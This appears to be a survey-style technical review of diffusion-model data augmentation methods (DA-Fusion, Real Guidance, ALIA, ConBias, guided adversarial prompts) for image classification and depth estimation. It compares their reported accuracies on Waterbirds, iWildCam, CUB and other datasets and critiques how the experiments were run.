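The main tests used this dataset and two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC (20 classes) and COCO (80 classes). Each photograph was labeled by its largest object. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Only its final layer was trained, for 10,000 steps. The baseline used random flips and rotations. Each result is a mean over eight trials. For leafy spurge, DA-Fusion made 50 edits per photograph instead of ten.

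DA-Fusion beat the baseline by up to 10 points on Pascal VOC and COCO with class names hidden, and by up to 5 points with the classes erased. Typical gains are smaller. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports about 3 points on Pascal VOC, 5.5 on COCO and 1.6 on leafy spurge with names hidden.

The drop from 10 points to 5 suggests that much of the gain came from what the diffusion model had already learned about the classes, and Trabucco and colleagues interpret it the same way. But erasing 80 classes may have made the model worse at generating everything else, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. The scores are probably slightly too high for every method, because Trabucco and colleagues checked validation accuracy every 200 steps and reported the best value.

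They also varied the settings:

- **Random strength.** Drawing the strength from four levels instead of fixing it at 0.5 increased the overall gain over the baseline by 51%. The fixed-strength version still beat the baseline.
- **Share of edited images.** Using edits 70% of the time was marginally better than 50%, and 20 edits per photograph marginally better than ten.
- **Stronger plain augmentation.** On Pascal VOC, DA-Fusion also beat RandAugment and CutMix, both at default settings.
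- **More real data.** On the full leafy spurge dataset, the gain was only 1.0 to 1.2 points.

The last result fits later findings. On five complete fine-grained datasets (birds, aircraft, flowers, cars and dogs), Wang and colleagues measured an average of 91.1% with DA-Fusion and 91.4% without it. In *Decoupled Data Augmentation for Improving Image Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers from scratch on birds, aircraft and cars, and DA-Fusion lowered the average from 79.5% to 76.8%.

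### Real Guidance and the value of a learned word

The rival method in these tests, Real Guidance, comes from a 2022 paper by Ruifei He and colleagues. It also applies SDEdit to real photographs, but its prompts use the ordinary class name instead of a learned word. Trabucco and colleagues ran it at a fixed strength of 0.5. When they erased the classes from the model, Real Guidance did about as well as flips and rotations. They took this as a sign that its gains may come from information in the class name.

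That seems right, but the test put Real Guidance at a disadvantage. After erasure, its prompt still used the class name, which the model had been trained to steer away from. With names hidden, its prompt was just "a photo". In both cases, only DA-Fusion had a working word for the class.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, reimplemented both methods in one codebase and reported no erasure. The bird and aircraft rows are averages over tests with 1, 5 and 10 images per class.

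| Dataset | Baseline | Real Guidance | DA-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 50.0% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (common objects) | 55.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-100 (common objects) | 65.3% | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 46.1% | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Aircraft models | 31.7% | 32.6% | 32.5% |
| Blood cells, 5 images per class | 60.0% | 70.7% | 63.9% |

On common objects, the learned word works no better than the class name. It helps with bird species, whose names Stable Diffusion handles poorly, but hardly helps with aircraft. Li and colleagues found that methods that also fine-tune the denoising network did better on both, so a single vector per class is probably too little to capture the fine differences between similar classes.

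Among natural photographs, the gains are largest on common objects, where leakage should also matter most. The classifiers started from scratch, while the diffusion model had trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Even so, any leaked information helps less than real photographs do. Li and colleagues used GIF, another diffusion method, to expand a fifth of the Caltech-101 training photographs to 21 times their number. A classifier trained on the expanded set reached 49.6% accuracy, against 54.3% for one trained on all the real photographs without edits.

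### Low and high edit strength

In *A Qualitative Review of GenAI-Based Methods for Data Generation and Augmentation*, Koch, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tried DA-Fusion on photographs of used car parts, such as starters and generators. Many look so alike that even skilled workers struggle to tell them apart. At 20% strength, the edited images were near-copies of the originals with small changes in texture. At 50%, texture and detail changed so much that similar parts became harder to distinguish.

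Adding the weak edits raised the classifier's accuracy on 308 kinds of industrial part from 71.4% to 77.5%, and adding the strong ones raised it to 75.3%. The strong edits cut the classifier's average confidence on ordinary test images from 69% to 40%. Koch and colleagues give one figure per setting without error bars. They also set aside a fifth of the edited images for testing, so it's unclear whether the accuracy figures cover only real photographs.

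High strength sometimes helps. In Li and colleagues' tests on Caltech-101, accuracy with Real Guidance rose steadily from 55.0% at strength 0.1 to 65.4% at 0.9, because Stable Diffusion can redraw a common object and still get the class right. For bird species, the same method worked best at 0.1. The best strength therefore depends on how well the model can draw the class from the prompt alone.

Trabucco and colleagues expected more photorealistic diffusion models to improve DA-Fusion, but results for Diff-Aug, a similar method that fine-tunes the denoising network as well as learning class words, suggest the opposite. With five photographs per bird species, Li and colleagues measured 60.4% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 44.7% with version 3.5, which drew sharper birds but lost details that distinguish species.

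### DA-Fusion and backgrounds

DA-Fusion does not target the background. SDEdit alters the whole image, and the prompt never mentions a setting. Trabucco and colleagues list the lack of control over what changes as a limitation, and they did not test the method on a spurious-correlation benchmark.

DA-Fusion has the same problems as SDEdit and textual inversion. Weak edits keep the lake, and a word learned only from birds on water may bring the lake back. Editing the whole image can also mix up the bird and its background. Chen and colleagues show a bird photograph in which the model turned a background person in red clothing into the bird's crest.

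Wang and colleagues ran an independent test on Waterbirds images. Unlike in the usual Waterbirds test, they trained classifiers on the original CUB photographs, with or without augmentation, and used Waterbirds only for testing. CUB's labels are species, so the classifiers presumably had to name the species, which would explain the low scores. Chen and colleagues reprinted these results and added results for Mixup, Real Guidance and their own method, De-DA.

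| Training images | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB only | 59.5% | 56.7% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 70.2% |
| + DA-Fusion | 60.9% | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| + Real Guidance | 61.1% | 56.1% | 70.7% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| + CutMix | 62.5% | 60.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| + Mixup | 66.7% | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 72.5% |
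| + Diff-Mix | 63.8% | 63.2% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
| + De-DA | 67.7% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 78.9% | 76.2% |

DA-Fusion made no real difference. The percentages fit the usual test set, which has 642 waterbirds on each background, and this would mean it classified nine more waterbirds correctly on water and nine more on land. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds stayed at 2.8 percentage points, so there is no sign that the classifier relied less on the background. CutMix and Mixup, which need no diffusion model, both scored higher than DA-Fusion in all four groups.

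Two methods that change which backgrounds go with which class did better on waterbirds on land. Diff-Mix, Wang and colleagues' own method, edits a photograph of one species using the learned word for another, so that the new bird appears in the old bird's surroundings. De-DA cuts out the bird, sometimes edits it with a diffusion model, and pastes it onto the background of a different species' photograph. De-DA therefore mostly swaps backgrounds, which probably gives it an advantage on Waterbirds.

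*SGD-Mix* (2025) prints the same DA-Fusion figures, so the figures in all three papers come from one measurement. Nobody appears to have used DA-Fusion to train a classifier on the skewed Waterbirds set. *DDB* uses that set, but it compares against the augmentation methods LISA, DISC and DaC, not DA-Fusion.

*DIAGen* (Lingenberg, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) found that DA-Fusion's edits mostly changed texture and small structural details. On 247 test images collected for the paper, which show objects in odd places such as a chair in space or a bicycle at the bottom of the sea, DA-Fusion beat flips, rotations and crops by only about one point. DIAGen's own version gained about two more. It adds noise to the learned words, gives less weight to poor edits, and has the language model GPT-4 write prompts that can name a place, the weather or the time of day.

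## ALIA: new backgrounds proposed from image captions

ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation), which Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds settings in the training photographs, whereas DIAGen has GPT-4 invent settings for an object. A captioning model describes the photographs, GPT-4 condenses the captions into a few scene descriptions, and a diffusion model edits the photographs to match each description. The user doesn't have to fine-tune any of these models or write the editing prompts.

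This could help with spurious correlations because the scenes come from all the classes together. In the fully correlated Waterbirds split, captions of landbirds mention forests and captions of waterbirds mention lakes. ALIA puts both kinds of bird into every scene, so some of the results should be waterbirds in forests and landbirds on lakes, the two combinations missing from the training set. However, ALIA can only use scenes found in the training photographs, so it won't propose snow if no photograph of any class shows it.

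### From captions to scenes

1. BLIP, an image-captioning model, writes a caption for every training photograph.
2. GPT-4 receives 200 of these captions, drawn at random, and summarizes them into descriptions of the settings, actions, camera positions and other image qualities that occur. Each description has to follow a fixed form, such as "a photo of a bird…".
3. A second request asks GPT-4 to remove anything specific to one type of bird and to return fewer than ten descriptions that cover as much variety as possible.
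4. The program puts the class name back into each description, because Dunlap and colleagues found that this often gave better edits.

The captions may get the species wrong without doing any harm, since only the setting matters.

Small samples are more of a problem, because they miss rare settings. If 1% of the captions mention snow, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. The code that Dunlap and colleagues released samples only 20 captions, to fit the language model's input limit, which raises that chance to about 82%. This doesn't matter much for Waterbirds, where both types of background are common.

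### Edits and filters

Dunlap and colleagues made the edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used SDEdit with a text prompt for two of their datasets and InstructPix2Pix for the third, Waterbirds. They made two edits of every photograph for each description so that enough edits would remain after filtering.

A CLIP filter removes edits that fail outright. For bird photographs, it compares each edit with "a photo of a bird" and with several alternatives, such as "a photo of a scene" and "a photo of geometric shapes", and drops the edit if an alternative fits better. This catches images that no longer contain a bird, but it can easily miss an edit that turns a gull into a warbler.

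A second filter targets such changes, along with edits that barely changed anything. It uses a classifier $f$ trained on the original photographs. Write $p_y(x)$ for the probability that $f$ gives to class $y$ on image $x$. Each class gets a threshold $t_y$, the average probability that $f$ gives to the correct label on that class's $n_y$ training images. For an edited image $x'$ whose most probable class is $\hat{y}$, the rule is

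$$t_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} p_y(x_i), \qquad \text{drop } x' \text{ if } p_{\hat{y}}(x') \ge t_{\hat{y}}$$

Suppose $f$ classifies bird species and has a threshold of 0.94 for gulls and 0.92 for warblers. Here are four made-up edits of one photograph of a gull on a beach:

| Edit | Prediction | Confidence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical to the original | Gull | 0.97 | 0.94 | Dropped |
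| Gull has turned into a warbler | Warbler | 0.95 | 0.92 | Dropped |
| Same gull, now on a fence | Gull | 0.71 | 0.94 | Kept |
| Same gull, in an unfamiliar forest | Warbler | 0.55 | 0.92 | Kept |

The rule drops the near-copy because $f$ already handles it as well as a typical training image, so it would add little. It drops the warbler because a confident wrong answer suggests that the bird itself has changed.

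The filter doesn't use the edited photograph's label. It keeps the images on which $f$ is unsure, which causes trouble when $f$ relies on the background. If an edit perfectly moves a mallard from a lake to a forest, a classifier trained on the fully correlated split may well predict "landbird" with high confidence, and the filter would then drop exactly the kind of image that the training set needs. The classifier may give the same output when the diffusion model has redrawn the duck as a sparrow.

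How often this happens depends on the thresholds. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly has thresholds close to 1, so the filter drops few edits. On other data, it can leave very few. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, ran ALIA on a set of 32,582 photographs of men and women and had only 260 edits left to add after this filter.

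ALIA adds a random sample of the remaining edits to the original photographs. Dunlap and colleagues made this sample the same size as a set of real photographs they had held back for comparison. The sample came to 20% of the training set for CUB, 37% for iWildCam and 74% for Waterbirds.

### iWildCam: new camera locations

The largest gain was on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras with no deliberately built spurious correlation. Dunlap and colleagues used a subset with 6,052 training images in seven classes, six for kinds of animal and one for empty scenes. The test images come from two camera locations that do not appear in training.

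ALIA's four descriptions for this dataset place the animal in a grassy field with trees, in a dark forest, near a large body of water, or on a dirt trail. The table gives accuracy on iWildCam and on the original CUB photographs, whose classes are 200 bird species. Each accuracy is the mean of three training runs of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The hand-written prompts describe the setting only as "in the wild" or "in nature".

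| Method | iWildCam | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 69.2% |
| RandAugment | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Images generated from text alone, hand-written prompt | 75.6% | 70.6% |
| Edits, hand-written prompt | 79.9% | 71.0% |
| Edits, ALIA prompts | 82.6% | 71.3% |
| Edits, ALIA prompts, with filters | 84.9% | 72.7% |
| Extra real photographs | 74.1% | 73.8% |

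On iWildCam, the full method gained 17 points over the original photographs and almost 11 points over adding the same number of real photographs. The second comparison favors ALIA because its scene descriptions came from photographs without animals taken at the test locations, whereas the extra real photographs came from other locations. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

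Anyone who sets up a wildlife camera will soon have pictures of the empty site, so this is realistic information to have. But the result doesn't show how well ALIA handles a new location when it can caption only the training photographs.

The test set is also imbalanced. Impalas and elephants make up about three quarters of it, but elephants are only 6% of the training images. Overall accuracy can therefore change by many points if the classifier gets better or worse at recognizing these two animals.

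When Dunlap and colleagues replaced SDEdit with InstructPix2Pix and kept the same scenes, accuracy fell to 76.2% (±4.8), which halved the gain. InstructPix2Pix often gave the photographs an airbrushed look or removed most of their content. They attribute these problems to its training pairs, which mostly show style changes in artistic images.

Weaker SDEdit edits reduced accuracy just as much. An edit strength of 0.3 with a text guidance of 5.0 gave 76.1%. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the 84.9% to a strength of 0.6 and a guidance of 7.5, but their table of settings lists 0.4 and 5.0 for iWildCam, so it's unclear which settings produced it.

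They chose these settings by eye. For each dataset they tried five values of edit strength and five of text guidance, looked at 40 edits of ten photographs, and picked the values that gave varied images while keeping the animal recognizable. This is sensible and needs no labelled test images, but it makes an automated method depend on human judgement. In the two iWildCam comparisons, that judgement could change the results by eight or nine points.

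Making two edits of every photograph took 7 hours for iWildCam, 6 hours for CUB and 2 hours for the much smaller Waterbirds split, or two to three seconds per edit. If these times cover only one scene description, the full sets of edits would have taken between 14 and 42 hours on the same hardware. RandAugment and CutMix run during training and add almost no time.

### CUB, and the comparison with text-only generation

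CUB has no change of location or background between training and test, so it tests whether ALIA helps when there is no such shift to correct. RandAugment did slightly better than ALIA, at 72.9% against 72.7%, though a bar chart in the same paper gives ALIA 72.2%. All the methods' scores are probably slightly inflated, because the test images were also the validation images used to choose settings.

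These figures are corrected. Dunlap and colleagues first claimed improvements of up to 15%, which their project page still lists. A user then found a bug in how their code saved checkpoints. When Dunlap and colleagues reran the experiments, plain augmentation beat ALIA on CUB, and in the revised paper of October 2023 they claim improvements of up to 7%.

On CUB, accuracy rose until Dunlap and colleagues had added about 1,000 edited images, a fifth of the original training set, and then declined. With images generated from text alone, accuracy fell almost from the start and was below the baseline at 2,000 images. They suspect that text-only images differ from real photographs in ways that a classifier overfits to, whereas edited photographs stay closer to the original data. They list the best number of images to add as an open question.

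From this they conclude that editing is better than generating from scratch when the task is specialized. The main comparison overstates editing's advantage because the prompts also differ. ALIA gets several scenes and filters, while text-only generation gets one vague sentence. In a fairer comparison, where both use the same hand-written prompt, editing leads by 4.3 points on iWildCam, which is about the size of the spread between runs, and by 0.5 points on CUB.

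Michaeli and Fried (2024), in *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation*, found the opposite on CUB. In their pipeline, which filters out low-quality images, text-only generation reached 82.1% accuracy and SDEdit at strength 0.5 reached 80.7%. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of images made from scratch. On aircraft and cars, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points. In principle, editing has a clear advantage when the model can't draw the class from its name, but neither study gives strong evidence that this advantage affects accuracy.

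Michaeli and Fried also tested ALIA itself on five complete fine-grained datasets, on top of whichever plain augmentation had worked best for each:

| Dataset | Best plain augmentation | With ALIA added |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| Car parts (CompCars) | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Cars | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Textures (DTD) | 69.7% | 69.1% |

ALIA lowered accuracy slightly on four of the five. DA-Fusion had similar results on complete datasets, which suggests that edited images help little when the training set is already fairly large and representative. The case for using ALIA therefore depends on its results on incomplete datasets.

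### Waterbirds: the fully correlated split

On the fully correlated split, Dunlap and colleagues compared ALIA with adding the 839 real minority images they had set aside, which were all the minority images in the standard training and validation sets combined.

SDEdit failed on these pictures. In the edits that Dunlap and colleagues show, the bird is always badly distorted or gone altogether. This fits the earlier estimate that noise wipes out a small bird before it wipes out the lake. They switched to InstructPix2Pix, rewording each description as an instruction. GPT-4's seven scenes were:

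- **Forest:** "in a bamboo forest with a green background", "standing in the snow in a forest" and "standing on a tree stump in the woods".
- **Water:** "flying over the water with a city skyline in the background", "swimming in a lake with mountains in the background" and "standing on the beach looking up".
- **Neither:** "perched on a car window".

The car window probably comes from a caption that misread one of the cut-and-paste images.

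ALIA scored 71.4% class-balanced accuracy (± 1.9), about 7 points more than the other augmentation methods. Only adding real photographs did better. ALIA was about as accurate as the other methods on birds with matching backgrounds, so its gain came from birds with mismatched backgrounds.

Nearly all of the gain depended on the prompts. The edits gave 63.6% with the hand-written prompt "an iNaturalist photo of a { } in nature" and 70.2% with ALIA's seven scenes. Adding the filters to ALIA's scenes raised the result to 71.4%, but that increase was smaller than the spread between runs. The lack of a measurable effect is unsurprising because $f$ had learned from the fully correlated images.

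This doesn't show that the captions or GPT-4 were necessary. The hand-written prompt includes no background, so the test compares seven specific scenes with none. A person who knew about the problem could easily have written "in a forest" and "on a lake", and I expect those prompts would do about as well. ALIA would contribute more on data where nobody knows which backgrounds occur.

Dunlap and colleagues say that 71.4% is much lower than the best methods achieve on Waterbirds. Those methods usually train on the standard split, whereas Dunlap and colleagues use a version they describe as subsampled to exaggerate the gains from real data, so the results aren't directly comparable.

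### How far ALIA breaks the correlation

Suppose that every edit succeeded and that the 839 added images were spread evenly over the seven scenes. The training set would then look like this:

| Group | Original | With ALIA | With real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 874 | 1,153 | 874 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 279 | 650 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 81 | 189 |
| Waterbird on water | 265 | 346 | 265 |
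| Either bird on a car window | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Only about 360 of the 839 edits would fill the two missing groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. About as many would add landbirds in forests and waterbirds on water, because ALIA has no information about which combinations are missing and puts every class in every scene. Among images with a land or water background, the background would still match the bird in 81%, down from 100%. If the real photographs were added instead of the edits, it would match in 58%.

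Even an 81% correlation should help a lot. Networks trained on the standard split, with a 95% correlation, get well over half of the mismatched birds right. But when Chakraborty and colleagues retrained a classifier on the edited images that Dunlap and colleagues had released, it still got most of them wrong:

| Method | Class-balanced accuracy | Accuracy on mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 67.1% | 44.9% |
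| CutMix | 67.9% | 45.6% |
| ALIA | 69.6% | 48.2% |
| ConBias, InstructPix2Pix edits | 72.9% | 60.5% |
| RandAugment | 73.7% | 60.2% |
| ConBias, pasted birds | 77.9% | 69.3% |

ALIA's supplement lists the 4,795 images of the standard split as training data. The baseline's 44.9% is far too low for that split, so the experiments probably used the fully correlated one.

ALIA gained 2.5 points here but scored 4 points below RandAugment. Dunlap and colleagues had found ALIA about 7 points ahead. Both studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the disagreement probably comes from training details, such as how strongly RandAugment distorted the images or which checkpoint each study kept. A validation set without mismatched birds is a poor basis for either choice. The evidence that ALIA beats plain augmentation on Waterbirds is weak.

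ConBias, Chakraborty and colleagues' method, helps explain why ALIA falls short. It uses the same captions to count how often each class appears with each object or setting, such as "beach", "forest" or the two together. Then it generates images only for the combinations that one class lacks. With InstructPix2Pix as the editor, as in ALIA, knowing which combinations were missing raised accuracy on mismatched birds from 48.2% to 60.5%.

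The full method generates an empty scene with Stable Diffusion, then cuts out a real bird along its outline and pastes it in. This keeps the bird intact, and it added another 9 points. The Waterbirds test images were also made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds, which may account for part of the improvement.

RandAugment, which uses no diffusion model, did as well as the targeted InstructPix2Pix edits, possibly because its color shifts make green and blue less reliable signs of forest and water. The benefit probably depends on the choice of operations, since Roder and Schweighofer found that a heavy mix of Mixup, CutMix and color changes worsened results on fully correlated data.

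ALIA looks somewhat better on real photographs. For the first version of their paper, Dunlap and colleagues built a biased set of aircraft photographs, which they later replaced with Waterbirds because of problems with the data. The aircraft set's 400 training images show one Airbus model on roads and one Boeing model on grass, with both also appearing against the sky. Michaeli and Fried tested on the reversed combinations, where accuracy was only 10.2% with plain augmentation. ALIA raised this to 25.1% but lowered accuracy by 3 points on the combinations seen in training.

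This is a real improvement, but random guessing would get 50%. Michaeli and Fried think that ALIA's edits change the background too little. Their own method, SaSPA, keeps only the outlines in the source photograph and generates everything else from the prompt. One variant of it reached 41.5%, but changing more of the image also lowered that variant's accuracy on the familiar combinations by 6 points.

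Dunlap and colleagues suggest that a future version of ALIA could identify underrepresented pairs of class and setting and generate more of them. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, note that ALIA gets no feedback from the classifier it is meant to improve, so its prompts stay the same whether the classifier already classifies the resulting images correctly or fails on all of them.

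## Guided adversarial prompts: letting the classifier's errors choose the edits

Yeo and colleagues describe methods that fix their prompts in advance, such as ALIA, as open-loop. Their own closed-loop method, developed at the Swiss institute EPFL, tests prompts on an already trained classifier and adjusts them until the classifier misclassifies the edited images. The aim is to focus computation on images that the classifier can't yet handle.

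### The objective

The method edits the training photographs by inpainting with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which keeps the object and repaints everything else. The prompt for the repainting isn't in English. It consists of a few invented words, five for Waterbirds and ten for the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, and the method searches for the vectors $w$ that represent them. Textual inversion runs the same kind of search, but it looks for vectors that reproduce a set of pictures. Here the search solves

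$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(f(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda_t \big\lVert E_t(w) - e_t \big\rVert^2 - \lambda_i \cos\big(E_i(\tilde{x}), e_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited image, $y$ its label and $f$ the classifier.

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the negative of the classifier's ordinary loss, so minimizing it increases the classifier's loss. The other two terms, the guidance, pull the edits towards a target distribution, the kind of images the classifier will be used on. $E_t$ and $E_i$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, $e_t$ is the average encoding of written descriptions of the target, and $e_i$ is the average encoding of sample images. Yeo and colleagues used only the text term on Waterbirds and only the image term on iWildCam.

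This guidance needs either a description, which can be as short as "fog", or about 100 unlabelled images from the target. Yeo and colleagues call the guidance optional in the 2025 version of their paper. The method also needs object masks, which came from automatic segmentation tools.

Each search step generates images, runs the classifier on them and passes the gradient back through the classifier and every denoising step to the word vectors. This takes a lot of computation, so the search uses only five denoising steps per image. The search ran for 1,000 steps per prompt on Waterbirds and 10,000 on iWildCam with guidance.

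### Odd styles and second animals

Without guidance, the search produces what Yeo and colleagues call adversarial prompts. The images generated from these prompts raise the classifier's loss, but often have strange styles unlike those of the test images. On Waterbirds, the backgrounds were not recognizable as either land or water. A classifier has many weaknesses, and fixing one that never comes up in testing doesn't raise the test score.

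A worse problem is that the search can raise the loss by making the label wrong. On iWildCam, the diffusion model drew an elephant next to a giraffe in a photograph labelled "giraffe". The mask doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the original animal's pixels. Image guidance doesn't either, and may encourage it, because the sample photographs probably contained animals, so their average encoding partly represents "animal" as well as the place.

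For iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues therefore replaced the adversarial loss with one that rewards uncertainty. With $K$ classes and $p_k$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x})$$

With seven iWildCam classes, the loss has a minimum of $\log 7 \approx 1.95$, reached when the classifier finds all of them equally likely. If the classifier puts 94% on one class and 1% on each of the others, the loss is 3.96, whether or not that class is the right one. Replacing an obvious giraffe with an obvious elephant therefore does not lower the loss. The loss still allows new animals from outside the seven classes. The search for guided prompts did not use the classifier for its first 2,000 steps, so that the prompt could first settle near the target location.

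For Waterbirds, which has only two classes, the search minimized $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Yeo and colleagues describe this as equivalent to minimizing $\log p$, the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Both push $p$ down, but they behave differently once the classifier is wrong. At $p = 0.01$, $-\log(1-p)$ has almost reached its minimum of 0, while $\log p$ is $-4.6$ and can fall without limit. The loss they used therefore has little further effect at that point, and the guidance mainly steers the search, which probably helps to keep the images sensible.

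Yeo and colleagues also test their method on depth estimation, in which a network predicts how far away each part of a scene is. The label is a depth map, and a model called ControlNet generates a new picture to fit it. They show that as the search goes on, the pictures lose detail and stop matching their depth maps. They use two more remedies for this, either stopping the search when the loss reaches a threshold or generating the images with SDEdit, which starts from a partly noised original.

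### Why waterbirds end up on land

Yeo and colleagues used the fully correlated split of Waterbirds. Their text target was the average encoding of ALIA's seven scene descriptions, three of them forests and three of them water. This target favours neither background strongly, so the adversarial loss can steer the edits toward either one.

In a photograph of a duck on a lake, the search can change only the background, because the duck's pixels are fixed. The classifier relies heavily on the background, so among backgrounds close to the target, a forest raises the loss far more than another lake would. For the same reason, the search puts landbirds on water. It finds four separate prompts for each class, so the backgrounds of the two classes can change in opposite directions, whereas ALIA uses the same prompts for both.

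Nobody has to specify which combinations are missing, or even that the background is the problem. ConBias gets this information by counting captions, whereas this method gets it from the classifier's mistakes. The method therefore depends on a classifier that makes those mistakes. If the classifier already ignored the background, its errors would not steer the search toward forest backgrounds for ducks.

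ALIA's second filter drops images that the classifier confidently misclassifies. Yeo and colleagues couldn't apply it to images designed to cause errors, so they left it out for both methods.

### Waterbirds: accuracy against the number of added images

Yeo and colleagues added up to 839 images, the same number as in ALIA's tests, and then repeated the experiment with a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth as many (about 52). They measured accuracy on a balanced set, over three runs, and published curves instead of a table. The comparison included training without extra data, CutMix, RandAugment, and inpainting with four kinds of prompt:

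- **The neutral prompt "nature".** This was the baseline for the other prompts.
- **Adversarial prompts.** They did about as well as "nature" when there were few added images, and worse when there were many.
- **ALIA's prompts.** They beat "nature" at every size.
- **Guided adversarial prompts.** They beat every other method when there were few added images.

If about 360 of ALIA's 839 edits fill the missing groups, as estimated earlier, a method that made only edits of that kind would need about 360 images to supply as many. Its lead should then be large when few images are added and shrink as more are added, which fits the claim that the advantage is needing less data.

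The figure they do print for guided adversarial prompts is 84.0%, presumably with all 839 images. It comes from a comparison of ways to supply the target:

| Guidance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions, squared distance | 84.0% |
| Text descriptions, cosine similarity | 82.5% |
| Sample images, textual inversion | 83.6% |
| Sample images through CLIP, squared distance | 77.3% |
| Sample images through CLIP, cosine similarity | 72.7% |

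Yeo and colleagues picked the best row for their main experiment. If these are test accuracies, which seems likely, that choice makes 84.0% slightly too high. The 11-point range shows that the guidance matters a lot, and seven sentences worked at least as well as sample photographs.

The 84.0% is not comparable with the 71.4% that ALIA scored in its own tests. ALIA edited Waterbirds with InstructPix2Pix, which can alter the bird, whereas this method pastes the original bird pixels back. Pasting also makes the training images more like the test composites.

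The head-to-head comparison avoids most of this problem because Yeo and colleagues also ran ALIA's prompts through inpainting, but they list an edit strength of 0.3 for ALIA on Waterbirds and 1.0 for their own method. At 0.3, the original photograph keeps a weight of about 0.77 in Stable Diffusion's schedule, so most of a lake background would survive. However, they also report that images from ALIA's prompts look closer to the target than those from the prompt "nature", so the backgrounds must have changed somewhat. If the listed value is right, part of their method's lead over ALIA comes from edit strength rather than feedback.

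### iWildCam: 2,224 added images

On iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues randomly sampled 64 unlabelled photographs from each of four groups (the two test locations, each by day and by night) and optimized one guided prompt per group. The method therefore uses images from the test locations beforehand, as ALIA did. Some of the resulting images camouflage the animal by surrounding it with grass and bushes.

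They ran the search against two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (a transformer that processes an image as patches), and trained each on both sets of images. The neutral prompt was "a camera trap photo of" followed by the class name.

| Added images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Guided prompts found with the ResNet | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| Guided prompts found with the ViT | 83.9% | 77.2% |

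The guided prompts improved the ResNet's score by 11 points. Yeo and colleagues conclude that feedback from a model produces data tailored to that model, but the table supports this only for the ViT, since the ResNet did equally well with images found using either model. They also say that images found with one model still help another, but the ViT did slightly worse with the ResNet's images than with the neutral ones.

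With a quarter as many images (556), adversarial prompts and guided adversarial prompts lost only 1 to 3 points, while ALIA's prompts lost 9. This is the strongest evidence for data efficiency outside Waterbirds, but the methods also used different training procedures. Yeo and colleagues tried two procedures for each method and kept the better one. For ALIA, this was training the whole network for 100 epochs (passes through the data). For their own method, it was retraining only the last layer of an existing classifier for 20 epochs, which should make the result depend less on the number of images, whichever method chose them. Judging by its file name, the existing classifier also appears to have been trained with RandAugment, which may account for some of the gain.

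ALIA's own tests reached 82.6% on iWildCam without its filter and 84.9% with it, which is as good as the 84.0% here. So at the full 2,224 images, the evidence for closed-loop prompts depends on a rerun of ALIA that scored lower than the original.

### Fog and blur in depth estimation

The depth tests apply the method to changes in weather and image quality, which affect the look of the whole scene. The background isn't a spurious feature in these tests. Yeo and colleagues trained on indoor scenes and tested on the same kind of scene with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The corruptions came from two standard sets, Common Corruptions and 3D Common Corruptions, the second of which accounts for scene geometry.

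Prompting the model with "fog" alone produced a mild haze. Adding the adversarial loss thickened it, because thin fog has little effect on the depth network. For fog and blur in both sets, guided adversarial prompts worked better than guidance alone once there were enough added images. For defocus blur, ten extra images with guidance gave a large improvement.

When guided by the word "fog", the model drew fog that grew denser with distance, as real fog does. When guided by 100 sample images from Common Corruptions, it drew fog spread evenly over the picture, as in that benchmark. Image guidance usually scored better, but some of its advantage may come from copying the quirks of the test set. Both kinds of guidance failed to reproduce some corruptions, such as noise.

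The table gives prediction errors for unguided prompts, averaged over all corruptions. The two networks' errors are on different scales.

| Added images | U-Net, clean | U-Net, Common | U-Net, 3D Common | DPT, Common | DPT, 3D Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.76 | 3.42 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 3.88 | 3.51 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 3.40 | 3.28 |
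| Adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
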